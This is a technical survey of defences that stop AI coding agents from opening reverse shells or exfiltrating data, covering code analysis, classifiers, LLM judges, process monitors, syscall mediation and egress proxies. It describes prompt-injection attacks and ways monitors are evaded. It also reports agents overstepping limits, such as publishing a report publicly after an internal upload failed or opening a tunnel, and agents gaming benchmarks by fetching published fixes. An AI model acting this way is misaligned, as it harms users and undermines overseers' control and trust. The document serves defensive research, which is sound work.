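Structural analysis starts by parsing the program's text into a tree that contains every function call, argument and variable. A rule can then match calls to the function that starts another program and ignore the function's name in a comment. Invariant Labs, which makes guardrails for agents, applies this analysis to tool calls. Its software parses the Python code that an agent is about to run, reports syntax errors, and passes the code to Semgrep, a widely used tool that searches code for structural patterns.

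Data-flow analysis follows values through the program. The analyst names a source, such as the function that returns a new connection, and a sink, such as the input of a shell. The tool then looks for a path from the source to the sink through assignments and function calls.

In a reverse shell, the path between the connection and the shell is slightly hidden, because the shell inherits the connection through its descriptors and the connection doesn't appear in the call that starts the shell. The analyser therefore needs a model of the system calls involved, so that it can record that descriptor 0 now refers to the connection and that a program started afterwards will read from it. If a program relays text between a shell and a connection without reassigning descriptors, the analyser has to follow the bytes from the network into the shell's input and from the shell's output back to the network.

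With such a model, the analyser treats all three programs correctly. It passes the health check because the connection doesn't feed a shell, and the build script because its shell takes no input from the network. It should also pass the file that combines the two, because no path joins the socket to the shell. For the reverse shell, it can report the path line by line, so the user and the AI model can see exactly why it refused the code.

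To detect exfiltration, the analysis looks for a path from reading a private file to sending data over the network, but it can't tell whether that path is a leak. A program that reads an access key and sends it to the cloud service that issued it contains the same path as one that sends the key to a stranger. Without a list of acceptable destinations, a detection rule must flag both or pass both.

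The method takes more work than matching text because it needs a parser for each language and descriptions of the library functions that matter. It also needs the program itself, but a log entry may contain only the name of the file that was run. It can miss a path that depends on something known only at run time, such as code that the program downloads, and it can report a path that the program would never take.

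Meta's *CodeShield* is a scanner of this kind for code that language models write. It combines Semgrep rules with text patterns and supports eight programming languages. The first layer of checks takes under 100 milliseconds, and code that looks suspicious then gets a fuller analysis, which takes about 300 milliseconds on average. According to Meta, about 90% of inputs in production need only the first layer.

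Meta says CodeShield covers more than 50 categories in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. Most of these categories describe mistakes, such as code that would let an attacker break into the finished program. A reverse shell can work as intended without containing any such mistake. Meta also lists malicious code from prompt injection among the risks covered, but says CodeShield addresses that risk "in conjunction with other scanners". A team that installs CodeShield to stop reverse shells should check which of its rules, if any, detect them.

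### Scoring a command

A learned classifier uses a score learned from examples instead of a hand-written rule. It splits a command into tokens (words, numbers and symbols), converts them into a list of numbers, and calculates a score for how closely the command resembles the harmful commands in its training data. The system flags the command if the score exceeds a threshold.

Splitting a command into tokens matters more than splitting English text, because punctuation changes what a shell command does. *Shell Language Processing* (2021) presents a tokeniser built for Unix shells and gives examples of commands on which ordinary language tools fail. Trizna and colleagues compare three ways of splitting: at spaces, at the boundary between words and punctuation, and into fragments that occur often in the data. They also compare ways of turning tokens into numbers. The simplest records only whether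 each token in a fixed vocabulary is present. Other methods give rare tokens more weight or preserve the order of tokens.

Few tokens show on their own whether a command is harmful. In Trizna and colleagues' data, 1,489 tokens occurred in both the harmful and the harmless commands, so the classifier has to learn from combinations. For example, suppose opening a socket adds 2 to the score, starting a shell adds 2, and the threshold is 3. The health check and the build script score 2 each and pass. The reverse shell scores 4, but so does the pasted file. To separate those two, the classifier needs another feature, such as the call that reassigns descriptors or the order of the tokens. Many classifiers therefore count n-grams, which are runs of neighbouring tokens.

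A combination can also be spread over several commands. *Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning* (2021) joins a new process's command to its parent's and scores the two as one sample. Trizna and colleagues give a query that groups all the commands that one parent process starts within five minutes.

Real reverse shells are scarce in company logs, so researchers make their own examples. Trizna and colleagues filled templates of known attacks with addresses, file names and other values, some taken from real activity on a network of about 50,000 Linux machines. Momeni and colleagues had a language model write 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless commands, which took about 20 minutes. They later added verdicts from analysts who investigated alerts, and gradually reduced the weight of old verdicts to zero over 180 days.

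Google's classifier is small because it has to keep up with an enormous stream of logs, and Momeni and colleagues judged that models with tens of millions of parameters would need too much computation. They were surprised that counting n-grams worked as well as methods that try to represent a command's meaning. One reason they suggest is that a telltale fragment stands out in a list of n-grams but is harder to pick out once a model condenses a long command into one representation.

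The n-gram model replaces network addresses and numbers before scoring. This presumably keeps it from memorising particular addresses, but then the score can hardly reflect whether a connection goes to the same machine or to an unknown one. That may not matter much for a reverse shell, but it does for exfiltration, where often only the destination distinguishes a leak from a routine upload.

The threshold sets the balance between missed attacks and false alarms. Google sets it so that the classifier produces about as many investigations per day as its analysts can handle. At an agent's checkpoint, the threshold would control how many harmless commands the harness refuses. A classifier can catch a variant that no rule describes, but it can also flag an unusual harmless command that resembles an attack. A score of 0.93 alone also gives the model little information about what to change in its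 command.

### Asking a second model

A language model can read the command together with the user's request and judge whether the request calls for it. Rashidi observes that most access controls check only whether the agent may perform this type of action, not whether the user wants it done now.

An incident at Anthropic shows why the request matters. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when the upload failed, decided to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The two uploads look much alike to a data-flow analyser because each reads a file and sends it over the network. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked the second upload and prompted the user for next steps.

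Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes what this classifier blocks by default. The long list includes:

- downloading code and executing it;
- sending sensitive data to external addresses;
- opening a tunnel or reverse shell that makes a local service reachable from the internet;
- using a tunnel, a reverse shell or altered network settings to reach a public host other than by a direct request;
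- committing a change that would send secrets out of the repository when it runs later.

The last item covers code that does nothing when the agent writes it but leaks data when the project's automated build runs it. By default, the classifier allows the agent to make ordinary read-only web requests, install packages the project already declares, and send a credential to the service it belongs to.

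The rules are written in ordinary prose, and Anthropic's configuration reference sorts them into four tiers. The first tier is unconditional blocks, which nothing the user writes can lift. The second is blocks that can have exceptions, and the third is the exceptions themselves. The fourth is the user's own words, which clear a remaining block only if they describe the exact action. Data exfiltration is in the first tier, so a user who wants such a transfer has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. However, what counts as exfiltration depends on a list of trusted destinations, which initially contains only the working folder and the servers already configured for its repository.

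The health check and the build script would normally pass, since a user who asks for a working service can expect both. The reverse shell matches two of the written rules. For the pasted file, the judge has to work out from the code that the socket and the shell are unrelated. A capable model can probably do this for a short program, though it may skip paths that an analyser would follow.

Designers have to choose what a classifier reads before it judges an agent's action. Claude Code's classifier reads the user's messages, the project's instruction file and most of the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the results of tool calls, which might contain injected instructions. In Anthropic's example, an agent reads a file telling it to post its access keys to a web address. The classifier can block the attempt without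 reading the file, because the user never mentioned that address.

When the agent acts on an identifier from earlier output, this protection also prevents the judge from checking whether the identifier is real or invented. OpenAI's reviewer in Codex, by contrast, sees relevant tool outputs as well as the agent's visible messages, and it can make its own read-only checks. It has more information about the situation, but that includes some of the material that may have misled the agent.

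Both judges handle surface disguises better than a text rule can. Anthropic instructs its classifier to assess the real effect of an action, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script. But if a test file came with the repository, the judge receives only the command that runs the tests, unless the file's contents appear in the messages or tool calls.

Some actions never reach the judge, although supporters describe it as a single checkpoint. Claude Code skips it for read-only actions, most edits inside the project folder, and commands that match a narrow rule the user has approved, such as one that allows the project's tests to run. Claude Code suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let arbitrary code through. Users can also choose to send nearly all shell commands to the judge. Codex's judge reviews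 only requests to go beyond the sandbox.

A model judge takes far more time and compute per command than the other methods, because the harness must wait for an answer before running the command and the judge must process part of the conversation each time. OpenAI found that more powerful models were better at recognising both risks and the user's intent, so a cheaper model is likely to be a worse judge.

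In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague remark as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change is not permission to overwrite its history. A version given only the tool calls made the opposite mistake and blocked actions the user had plainly requested. A judge's verdict is also less predictable than a rule's. Trębacz and colleagues describe this as trading determinism for expressivity, and they do not expect such systems to provide firm guarantees.

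The judge's advantage is that its refusal can include a reason the agent can understand. Claude Code usually returns the name of the matched rule, and the user can look up the blocked command and permit a retry. Both products count refusals to keep the agent from trying again in other words. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews.

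### Cheap tests first

Because some methods need far more resources than others, most working systems run a less demanding method before a more demanding one. Google's loose text rule reduces up to 250 billion logged events a day to about 70,000. The classifier scores those and passes on about five. After the system removes duplicates, human analysts receive roughly one reverse-shell case every two days. Rashidi describes MCP-Guard, a similar system for tool servers that scans for patterns, then applies a trained classifier, and leaves the final decision to a language model.

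The judges in coding agents use the same arrangement internally. In Anthropic's published design, the first stage gives a one-word answer and is biased towards blocking. The model reasons through the case only if the first stage would block it, and this second stage clears many of the false alarms. *Auto Mode*, the documentation for the coding agent Qwen Code, describes the same two stages, and the second can also overturn the first. In both products, fixed rules run before either stage, so the harness refuses a command without calling the model if a user or an administrator has forbidden it outright.

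The second stage takes more compute and can correct the first stage's false alarms, but it never sees a harmful command that the first stage let through. However good the second stage is, the system misses at least as many attacks as the crude first stage does. Designers therefore make the first stage overcautious.

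## The case for watching what the process does

A programmer can write the same reverse shell in any language with socket access, using any variable names and any number of files, so a checker that reads source code can encounter endless variations. But a process needs system calls to open a connection or start another program, so every version makes the same few requests to the kernel. Supporters of process monitoring consider those requests more consistent evidence than source code. Monitoring also covers code that no checker has read, such as hostile code in a project's tests.

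A log of which programs started isn't enough to detect a reverse shell. Red Canary's *process streams* explains that when someone opens a reverse shell from an existing shell, the existing shell interprets most of the redirection itself and doesn't pass it to the kernel with the new process. Most monitoring tools then record only that an interactive shell started, and not the file descriptors, which hold the useful evidence.

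### Rules for a redirected descriptor

Falco and Tracee are open-source tools that monitor system calls on a Linux machine and report those that match a rule. Falco's *Default Rules* includes a rule that detects standard input or output redirected to a network connection. Aqua Security, which develops Tracee, gives the source code of Tracee's equivalent rule in *Process Standard Input Output Over Socket Detected* (2025).

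| | Falco | Tracee |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | A call that duplicates a descriptor | A call that duplicates a socket's descriptor, or one that connects a socket |
| Number compared | The call's result must be 0, 1 or 2 | The duplicate, or the socket being connected, must be 0, 1 or 2 |
| Connection compared | The descriptor must refer to an IPv4 or IPv6 connection | The remote address must be an internet address |
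| Exceptions | Harmless cases that the user describes | Addresses with an empty or zero port |
| Where it applies | Containers only | Containers and the host machine |
| Rating | "Notice", a low priority | High severity |

Tracee's additional trigger covers a socket that already has one of the three standard file descriptor numbers when it connects. Its exception for empty and zero ports is unexplained, but probably drops records of sockets with no real destination. Falco's exception is a template for each organisation to fill in, with suggestions to base it on the chain of parent processes or the container image, or to limit the rule to interactive terminals.

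Falco's rule applies only to containers, so it does not cover an agent that runs directly on a developer's laptop, even if Falco is installed there.

Neither rule checks that a shell is involved or that the connection leaves the machine. Aqua Security's *Standard I/O Over Socket*, the manual page for the Tracee rule, mentions external addresses, but the code tests only the type of address, so a redirected connection to a service on the same machine should match too. The page also lists remote administration, remote debugging and automation scripts as legitimate activities that may trigger the rule. The two projects give the same behaviour very different ratings, so they evidently disagree about how much a match proves.

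### When each rule fires

Sysdig, the security company that created Falco, has since written a replacement for the older kind of rule. Pellitteri and Susini (2025), in *Hunting reverse shells*, identify two design flaws in the original. The old rule fires each time a process reassigns one of the standard descriptors, so one reverse shell produces several alerts. It also fires before any shell exists, so it can't distinguish a reverse shell from a harmless program that redirects its output to a connection.

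The newer rule checks the file descriptors a shell has inherited after it starts successfully. It matches if standard input leads to a network connection and either standard output or standard error leads to the same one. Sysdig rates a match as critical.

In a reverse shell of the standard form, the rules fire as follows.

| Operation, in time order | Falco's default rule | Tracee's rule | Sysdig's newer rule |
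|---|---|---|---|
| Connect to the outside machine | No alert | Alert only if the socket is already descriptor 0, 1 or 2 | No alert |
| Attach the connection to 0, 1 and 2 | An alert for each descriptor | An alert for each descriptor | No alert |
| Start the shell | No further alert | No further alert | One alert |

If a person is going to read the alert, the delay from waiting for the shell hardly matters, because the last two operations usually happen within a fraction of a second. Waiting also gives the analyst one alert with much better evidence. The case for acting at the earlier step is stronger for a control that blocks calls, because it can stop the outsider before they have a working shell.

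None of the three rules should flag the health check or the build script from the previous section, or the file that combines them, because none of these programs attaches a socket to a shell. A monitor can check where each descriptor leads in the running process, while a static analyser has to infer it from the code.

### Which process holds the connection

Pellitteri and Susini sort reverse shells that use TCP, the usual protocol for them, into three groups. In the simplest group, the shell itself holds the connection, so a rule that checks the shell's file descriptors can detect it.

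In another group of reverse shells, a separate process holds the connection and relays text to and from the shell, usually through pipes. The shell's descriptors lead only to the pipes. Sysdig recognises this arrangement by linking a sequence of events. A program starts, connects outward, opens pipes and creates a child process, which then becomes a shell with pipes for input and output. Each event is ordinary by itself, so the monitor has to keep a record of what related processes have done.

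In the remaining group, the process with the connection runs the requested programs itself, without starting a separate shell. A rule triggered by a shell misses this, so Sysdig uses additional rules based on how a process combines connections, pipes and new programs. Defenders need a set of rules because the events that all three groups share, such as connecting outward and starting another program, are far too common to justify an alert.

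This grouping doesn't include a reverse SSH tunnel like the one ROME opened, because such a tunnel can carry traffic without starting a shell. Falco has a separate rule for outgoing SSH connections on certain non-standard ports.

System calls are weaker evidence of exfiltration, because a theft can make the same calls as an upload the user requested. Falco has a rule for unfamiliar programs that read sensitive files and another for file-copying tools that start in containers, but it describes such a tool only as a possible sign of exfiltration. The system call that opens a connection gives the monitor an address and a port, which are rarely enough to tell whether the user wanted the transfer.

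### Noise around agents

The main objection to process monitoring is that agents routinely start shells and open connections for legitimate reasons. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers*, an analysis of Windows machines, reports that a behavioural detection engine cannot distinguish some coding-agent activity from what an active intruder might do.

The problem is especially difficult for reverse shells that relay text through another process, because an agent's harness also connects outward, starts shells and reads their output through pipes. Pellitteri and Susini name VS Code's remote terminals and the servers of the AI code editors Cursor and Windsurf as sources of false positives. They say the false-positive rates are low but publish no figures, and Sysdig's researchers keep adding exceptions for customers.

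Other Falco rules assume a container whose contents rarely change. One default rule fires when a container runs a program that wasn't part of its original image. An agent that compiles and tests programs in a container may trigger this rule many times an hour. Coding agents also routinely install packages, which would trigger an optional rule that reports package managers starting in containers. That rule comes with the advice to deploy a new container instead of changing a running one.

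Falco's own descriptions contain many warnings about noise:

- The rule for redirected descriptors may generate noise and need adjustment.
- The rule for shells started by other applications already has about 40 exceptions, and Falco still tells users to allocate time for tuning it.
- The rule for network tools in containers needs engineering effort to avoid a high volume of legitimate events.
- The rule for connections to unlisted destinations "absolutely requires profiling your environment beforehand". Falco has deprecated it and leaves it disabled.

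Tuning a detection rule can also remove its protection. The simplest way to silence false alarms about an agent is to exempt every process it starts, but that would also exempt a reverse shell that a poisoned test file opens when the agent runs it. A safer exception would cover only a particular program and destination, such as the harness's connection to its model service.

That requires a monitor that can recognise the harness. Sysdig found that Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI each look different at the process level. Gemini CLI, for example, appears as the JavaScript interpreter, which also runs many unrelated programs, so Sysdig had to map the details of each installation. Sysdig's *Reference Library for Coding Agent Falco Threat Detection Rules* lists fields that add the agent's name and working folder to system-call events, so a rule can apply to one kind of session.

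This work is at an early stage. Grasso's *Introducing Prempti* presents an experimental project that brings Falco to coding agents. Prempti so far supports only Claude Code. According to *Introducing Prempti* (2026) from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, people are still defining the threat models and working out the right default policies.

### Holding a call until a decision

Even an accurate alert arrives after the event, which is too late to protect a key sent in a single request. Falco's rule for redirected descriptors, for example, checks a system call's return value, so it can't match until the call has finished.

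Software can respond faster than a person by killing the process as soon as it detects something harmful. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) tested one such system, AgentSentinel, which observes events and has a language model judge them afterwards. In 24 of 340 attacks, the full harm occurred even though AgentSentinel killed the process. In another 37, it acted after the attack had partly succeeded, for example when an exfiltration request had reached the attacker's server with truncated contents.

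Mediation removes the race because the kernel pauses a system call, passes its details to a separate program, and carries out or refuses the call depending on that program's response. AgentBouncer does this with seccomp, a filtering mechanism built into Linux, for calls that deal with files, programs, processes and the network. In the tested version, the agent's tools run in a container and AgentBouncer runs outside it, so hostile code in the container can't switch it off.

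AgentBouncer first checks for an earlier decision on the same request in the same session. If there is none, it checks a list of 60 routinely permitted operations, such as running standard system programs, and then any earlier approval that covers a whole folder or group of web addresses. It sends the request to a language model only if none of these checks settles it.

The model receives the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for it, but not the output of earlier tools. It judges whether the operation is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. It should refuse an unsafe operation, even one that seems necessary. Otherwise, the less necessary the operation is, the more certain the model must be that it is safe. For example, adding a line to the shell's start-up file is reasonable if the user asked to change the shell's settings, but not if the task was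 to update a project's documentation.

When AgentBouncer refuses a call, the program receives an ordinary permission error and can often continue. The agent also gets a note about the refusal in the tool's output.

Most network traffic is encrypted, so at the kernel level, installing a package and sending a stolen key can both appear as a connection to some address on port 443. AgentBouncer therefore refuses every direct connection except those within the machine or to its own egress proxy. The proxy decrypts web requests and shows the language model the full address and contents. In one test, an attack read a security configuration file and posted it to a server whose name suggested routine usage reporting. The model allowed the file to be read under three of the four attack methods, since reading it did no harm, but blocked the upload every time. For raw TCP connections, the model sees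 only the destination and port.

### What AgentBouncer stopped

Joos and Pradel combined 85 attack goals, including reverse shells and data exfiltration, with real software-repair tasks. They delivered each attack in four ways: an instruction in the task description, a malicious tool, an instruction to run a hostile script already on the machine, and hostile code that ran with the project's tests or when a program imported the project. The agent was mini-swe-agent with GPT-5.6 Luna, and AgentBouncer used the same model as its judge. An attack counted as successful if its intended effect occurred, such as a changed file or a request arriving at the attacker's server.

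| Defence | What it examines | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved when no attack was present |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| Llama Guard 4, prompt only | The initial prompt | 84.1% | 75.3% |
| Drift | Tool calls, compared with a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% |
| AgentSentinel | System events, after they occur | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| AgentSpec | Tool calls, compared with fixed rules | 28.8% | 63.5% |
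| Llama Guard 4, every tool call | The prompt and each tool call | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| AgentBouncer | System calls and web requests, before they take effect | 10.6% | 72.9% |

Small differences in the last column mean little because there were only 85 tasks. But the drop for Llama Guard 4 when it checked every tool call is large enough to be meaningful. It blocked attacks mainly by refusing most of what the agent tried to do.

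The results for hostile code in the project support the central argument for monitoring. Those attacks succeeded in every trial under Drift, which reads the agent's tool calls, and in 7.1% of trials under AgentBouncer. In the 100 network attacks, AgentSentinel's judge classified the connection to the attacker as safe 32 times, compared with twice for AgentBouncer's judge. AgentSentinel's judge did not receive web addresses or the contents of requests, so the difference reflects AgentBouncer's better information as well as its earlier intervention. The experiment did not include the judges built into Claude Code or Codex, so it doesn't show how mediation compares with the best code-checking systems now in use.

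AgentBouncer wrongly refused at least one system call in 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of harmless tool calls failed as a result. Many of the mistaken refusals in the attack runs were for a file that directory-listing programs read to turn numeric user IDs into names. If they can't read it, they print the numbers instead.

AgentBouncer added 47 seconds to an average task that otherwise took about a minute, and raised the cost of model calls by 38%, or about a third of a US cent. AgentSentinel added 4.5 times as much time and 9.6 times as much cost. Because AgentBouncer uses a permitted list and stored decisions, fewer than eight of the 28,167 requests in an average task reached the language model. Joos and Pradel calculate that sending them all to the model would have taken 25.5 hours.

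The language model was just as necessary. Without it, refusing everything not on the permitted list stopped every attack, but the agent solved only 8.2% of its tasks because it could not save changes to the project's files. In another test, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as both agent and judge, 7.7% of attacks succeeded, so the result doesn't depend on one model.

Most of the 36 successful attacks were single steps that weren't clearly harmful by themselves, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without sending it anywhere. Five of the 20 attempts to plant code in the shell's start-up file worked because AgentBouncer gave the judge the file's name but not the text being written. Two attacks got through because an earlier approval covered too much.

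Attackers can also try to influence the judge through the task description, which it reads. Attacks that planted instructions there succeeded in 14.1% of trials, compared with 7.1% for other attacks. Joos and Pradel adapted their attacks from an existing collection and didn't design them to defeat AgentBouncer, so an attacker who studied the system might do better. They also note that code written during a session may cause harm later, when an automated build runs it. If the build runs on another machine, AgentBouncer never receives the harmful system calls.

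## The case for closing the network by default

A closed network requires only a list of permitted destinations, whereas inspecting code and monitoring processes require a person or program to recognise harmful behaviour. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, made the case for network control in January 2026 in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. The guidance treats such control as mandatory for coding agents, on the grounds that an attacker who can't make the sandbox connect to arbitrary sites can neither take data out nor establish a remote shell "without additional exploits".

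A reverse shell and an upload both need a network connection, however the code is written. A defender who closes the network by default therefore doesn't have to parse the program, know its language or work out which process relays the text.

NVIDIA adds that attackers often get around checks in the harness by reaching a restricted tool through an approved one. A network rule enforced below the application still applies, because it covers every process in the sandbox.

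NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026) later described how such rules affected the team's own attacks over six months of assessments. Where outgoing traffic was properly restricted, the team had to send every instruction through the agent instead of opening a direct connection. This made its attacks slower and less reliable, because it had to keep the agent cooperative, get past filters on its output and restart sessions when it began to refuse. However, the team could often still obtain credentials by persuading the agent to reveal them in the chat. NVIDIA gives no success rates, so this evidence rests on the team's experience rather than on measurement.

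### The path of one request

Under default-deny egress, the sandbox blocks all outgoing traffic except what a rule permits. When an agent's package manager requests a library from a registry, a server that stores packages, the request has to pass several checks.

On Linux, the sandbox usually has its own network namespace, which gives a group of processes separate network interfaces, addresses and routes. A new namespace has no route to the outside, so the operator adds a single route to an egress proxy. In *Aegis OS* (2026), a design for running several coding agents on one machine, a small program inside the sandbox forwards requests to the proxy through a local socket. Each connection must include its sandbox's random token, so that one agent can't use another's permissions. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) goes further and runs each job in a microVM (a small virtual machine with its own kernel)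 that has direct channels to the host but no network card.

A simpler method is to configure programs to use the proxy, but a program can ignore that setting and connect directly. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents under security restrictions, therefore adds a firewall rule that rejects any traffic from the agent's user, including from child processes, that bypasses the proxy. A direct connection is refused, and a request through the proxy for an unlisted site gets an HTTP 403 (Forbidden) response.

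**Looking up the name.** The package manager asks the proxy to open a tunnel to the registry's host name and port. Something then has to look up the name's network address in DNS, the internet's directory of names. A lookup can itself carry data out, so strict designs don't let the sandbox make any. Ghosh's proxy looks the name up once, on the host. Even if the name is on the allowlist, the proxy refuses addresses on private networks, the host's own addresses and those of cloud metadata services, from which a machine can often obtain credentials. It then connects to the exact address it checked, because if it looked the name up again, whoever controls the name could supply a harmless address for the check and an internal one for the connection.

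The proxy compares the destination host and port with its rules. If nothing matches, it can refuse the request or ask a person. In Ghosh's system, the request waits up to two minutes for someone on the host machine to approve it, and the proxy doesn't look up the unlisted name until they do. NVIDIA recommends asking every time, because an attacker may later exploit a stored approval that was reasonable when it was given.

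The proxy can also check that the program connects to the host it requested. The TLS protocol encrypts HTTPS traffic, but the first message of a connection normally includes the server's name in readable form. Ghosh's proxy refuses the connection if this name differs from the requested host, or if the program has encrypted the name. Without this check, a program could request a permitted host and then reach another site served from the same address.

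**Decrypting the traffic.** Some proxies check only the requested host name. Anthropic notes that the proxy built into Claude Code's sandbox works this way and doesn't decrypt the connection. A proxy that decrypts the connection presents its own certificate in place of the registry's, reads the request, and forwards it over a second encrypted connection.

The package manager accepts the substitute certificate only if it trusts the authority that issued it. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection installed its own certificate authority in the sandboxes it used to train a model and configured common package managers to use it. Programs that keep a separate list of trusted authorities needed extra work, and programs that accept only one particular certificate cannot work with interception. Interception also makes passwords and private code readable at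 the proxy, so the operator has to protect it.

*Connection Escrow* (2026) proposes a system that avoids the substitute certificate. The system reads data inside the agent's process just before a supported encryption library encrypts it, then holds the encrypted message until a separate program decides whether to allow it. The connection stays encrypted all the way to the real server. The published version includes only a placeholder for that program, so it shows how to hold a message but not how to recognise a leak.

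Once the proxy can read the request, it can apply rules to the path, which identifies an item on the server, and the method, which specifies the action to take. GET normally fetches something, while POST and PUT normally send something. A rule can therefore let the agent fetch packages but not publish them.

Finally, the proxy records its decisions. Reflection's egress service attributes every request to a particular sandbox, which would have saved ROME's team the work of matching firewall timestamps against training records. In Ghosh's design, a separate program that the agent can't reach signs each decision, so that nobody can alter the record unnoticed. Ghosh's evidence is the project's own tests, including 13 end-to-end checks. They confirm that the mechanisms work as designed, but not that they would withstand a determined attacker.

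The checks differ in how much of the request they can see.

| Stage | Information available | Information missing |
|---|---|---|
| Forced route | Whether the traffic is going to the proxy | The purpose and contents |
| Name lookup | The name and the address behind it | What the program will send there |
| Destination check | The sandbox, host and port | The path, method and contents |
| Server-name check | The name in the first TLS message | The path, method and contents |
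| Request check on decrypted traffic | The path, method, headers and contents | Whether the user wanted the transfer |
| Log | Whatever the earlier stages could see | Anything that remained encrypted |

### Rules by address, domain and request

A rule can name an address and port, a domain, or a particular kind of request. Address rules are the fastest and work with any protocol. *SNAS* (Sharma, Muralidhar and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that controls outgoing traffic when the data company Snowflake runs its customers' code. A small program in the kernel compares each packet's destination with a list of addresses and ports. This took less than 50 microseconds in 99% of cases, while an ordinary proxy program added at least several times as much delay to each request. Customers can also connect to databases and other services that don't use HTTP.

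Address rules go out of date because large services often change their addresses. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which proposes a separate allowlist for each type of agent in a healthcare company, lists this as an implementation problem, since somebody must keep updating the list or install a controller that follows DNS. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents on Kubernetes, calls address rules insufficient for this reason and requires rules based on domain names. Unrelated sites may also share an address, so a rule that allows one of them allows the others too.

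Domain rules remain valid when a site's addresses change, and they are easier to write and review than address rules. Sharma and colleagues found them significantly more popular with Snowflake's customers. SNAS converts each domain name into addresses before a job starts, so customers can write domain rules while the packet filter enforces addresses. That list of addresses stays fixed during the job, and the filter can't distinguish between two sites that share an address.

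A proxy that applies the domain rules itself doesn't have this problem, but it can usually handle only web traffic. Docker therefore blocks other outgoing protocols from its agent sandboxes. Ghosh allows a tunnel for non-TLS traffic only when a rule names both the host and the port.

Allowing a domain permits access to everything on it. The allowlist in *Permission Denied* has 205 domains, adapted from the default list for the web version of Claude Code. A list this long spares the user many interruptions, but the operator has to consider what an agent could do on each site.

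Request rules are narrower. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) developed them while training a model to work in teams of agents. Some tasks asked the agents to repair bugs in public software, and the agents looked for the published repair instead. After the team removed the repair from the local copies, agents in 24 of 66 audited sessions from one task collection fetched the project or the repair from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The team couldn't disconnect every sandbox because setting up a task often involved downloading code and packages.

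The resulting policies are ordered lists of rules on host, path and method. Each list starts with the task's own rules, followed by ready-made sets for common package registries and a final rule that refuses everything else. The order matters for tasks in Go, because Go's public package service also offers later versions of the project that contain the repair. The team therefore puts rules that refuse the project and its copies ahead of the set that allows Go packages. These rules are meant to stop the agent from downloading the answer, but the same mechanism can stop it from sending data out.

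Zarov and colleagues added three features that make strict rules easier to use. When the proxy refuses a request, it returns the reason at once, so the program doesn't hang until it times out. An audit mode records what a policy would refuse without blocking anything, which lets an operator find legitimate requests that the rules fail to allow. The third feature gives a sandbox broad access during setup, then applies a stricter policy before the agent's first command. At the switch, the proxy closes every connection opened under the old policy so that a program started during setup can't keep using a connection that the new rules forbid.

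| | Address and port | Domain | Individual request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Any | Usually web traffic, if a proxy enforces the rule | Web traffic that the proxy can read |
| Needs decryption | No | No | Yes, for HTTPS |
| Main upkeep | Following changes of address | Adding newly needed sites | Knowing which paths and methods each task needs |
| Can allow downloads but refuse uploads on one host | No | No | Yes |

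### Enforcement outside the agent's reach

A network rule is of little use if the agent can edit it. In the Avalon-M1 sandboxes, agents had administrator rights and could rewrite almost any file, including the program that ran their commands. Zarov and colleagues therefore trusted nothing inside the sandbox and kept the network rules in an outside proxy and in the settings of the surrounding Kubernetes system.

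Snowflake also prepares for an attacker who escapes the sandbox and takes over the host machine, where the packet filter runs, so SNAS enforces its policy at two independent points. For each job, a central service compiles the permitted addresses and ports into a policy and signs it. The filter checks each packet as it leaves the sandbox, then wraps it with the policy's identifier and sends it to an egress proxy elsewhere. The proxy unwraps the packet and checks it again against its own copy of the policy. An intruder who disables the filter still has to get past the proxy, and can't forge a more permissive policy because only the central service holds the signing key.

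SNAS has been in production for two years and handles millions of jobs a day. Sharma and colleagues report that they have never observed a violation that passed both checks, though they caution that this isn't a formal guarantee. A violation that neither check recognised might also leave no noticeable sign. Both checks enforce the same policy, so if a customer's policy permits too much, the second check won't correct it.

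The model service needs separate treatment because the harness must be able to reach it, and its domain may offer much more than a model. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Grades the Agent?* that a provider may also store files, search the web or run code on request. When searches and code run on the provider's computers, their traffic leaves from there and does not pass through the operator's proxy.

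SplitBench, a framework for testing coding agents, sends model requests through a separate relay. By default, the relay forwards only requests for the model's output and blocks requests for the provider's other services. The relay also adds the provider's access key, so the agent never holds a key it could use elsewhere. Other traffic goes through a proxy that admits only the domains a task needs. In case an attacker takes over the relay or proxy, firewall rules keep both from reaching private addresses or the machine they run on. The researchers had agents attack SplitBench's grading, but they excluded the relay and proxy from those attacks and reviewed that code separately, so the results are not evidence that the network controls would hold.

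### A policy for a registry and a model

An operator can combine these parts for an agent that needs only a package registry and a model. Suppose the agent's harness runs in a sandbox that has no DNS and can reach only a proxy and a model relay. The proxy decrypts traffic to the registry, and the operator writes three rules.

| Order | Destination | Request | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model relay | POST to the path that returns the model's output | Allow; the relay adds the access key |
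| 2 | Package registry | GET for package listings and files | Allow |
| 3 | Anything else | Any | Refuse and log |

The next table shows how this policy treats four requests and how the outcomes would change if the second rule allowed the registry's whole domain.

| Attempt | Result | What decides it | Result if the whole registry domain is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse shell to an unknown host | Fails | No direct route; the proxy also refuses the host | Fails |
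| Package download | Succeeds | Rule 2 | Succeeds |
| Upload to the registry | Fails | The method doesn't match rule 2 | Succeeds, if the registry accepts it |
| Name lookup from the sandbox | Fails | The sandbox has no DNS | Fails |

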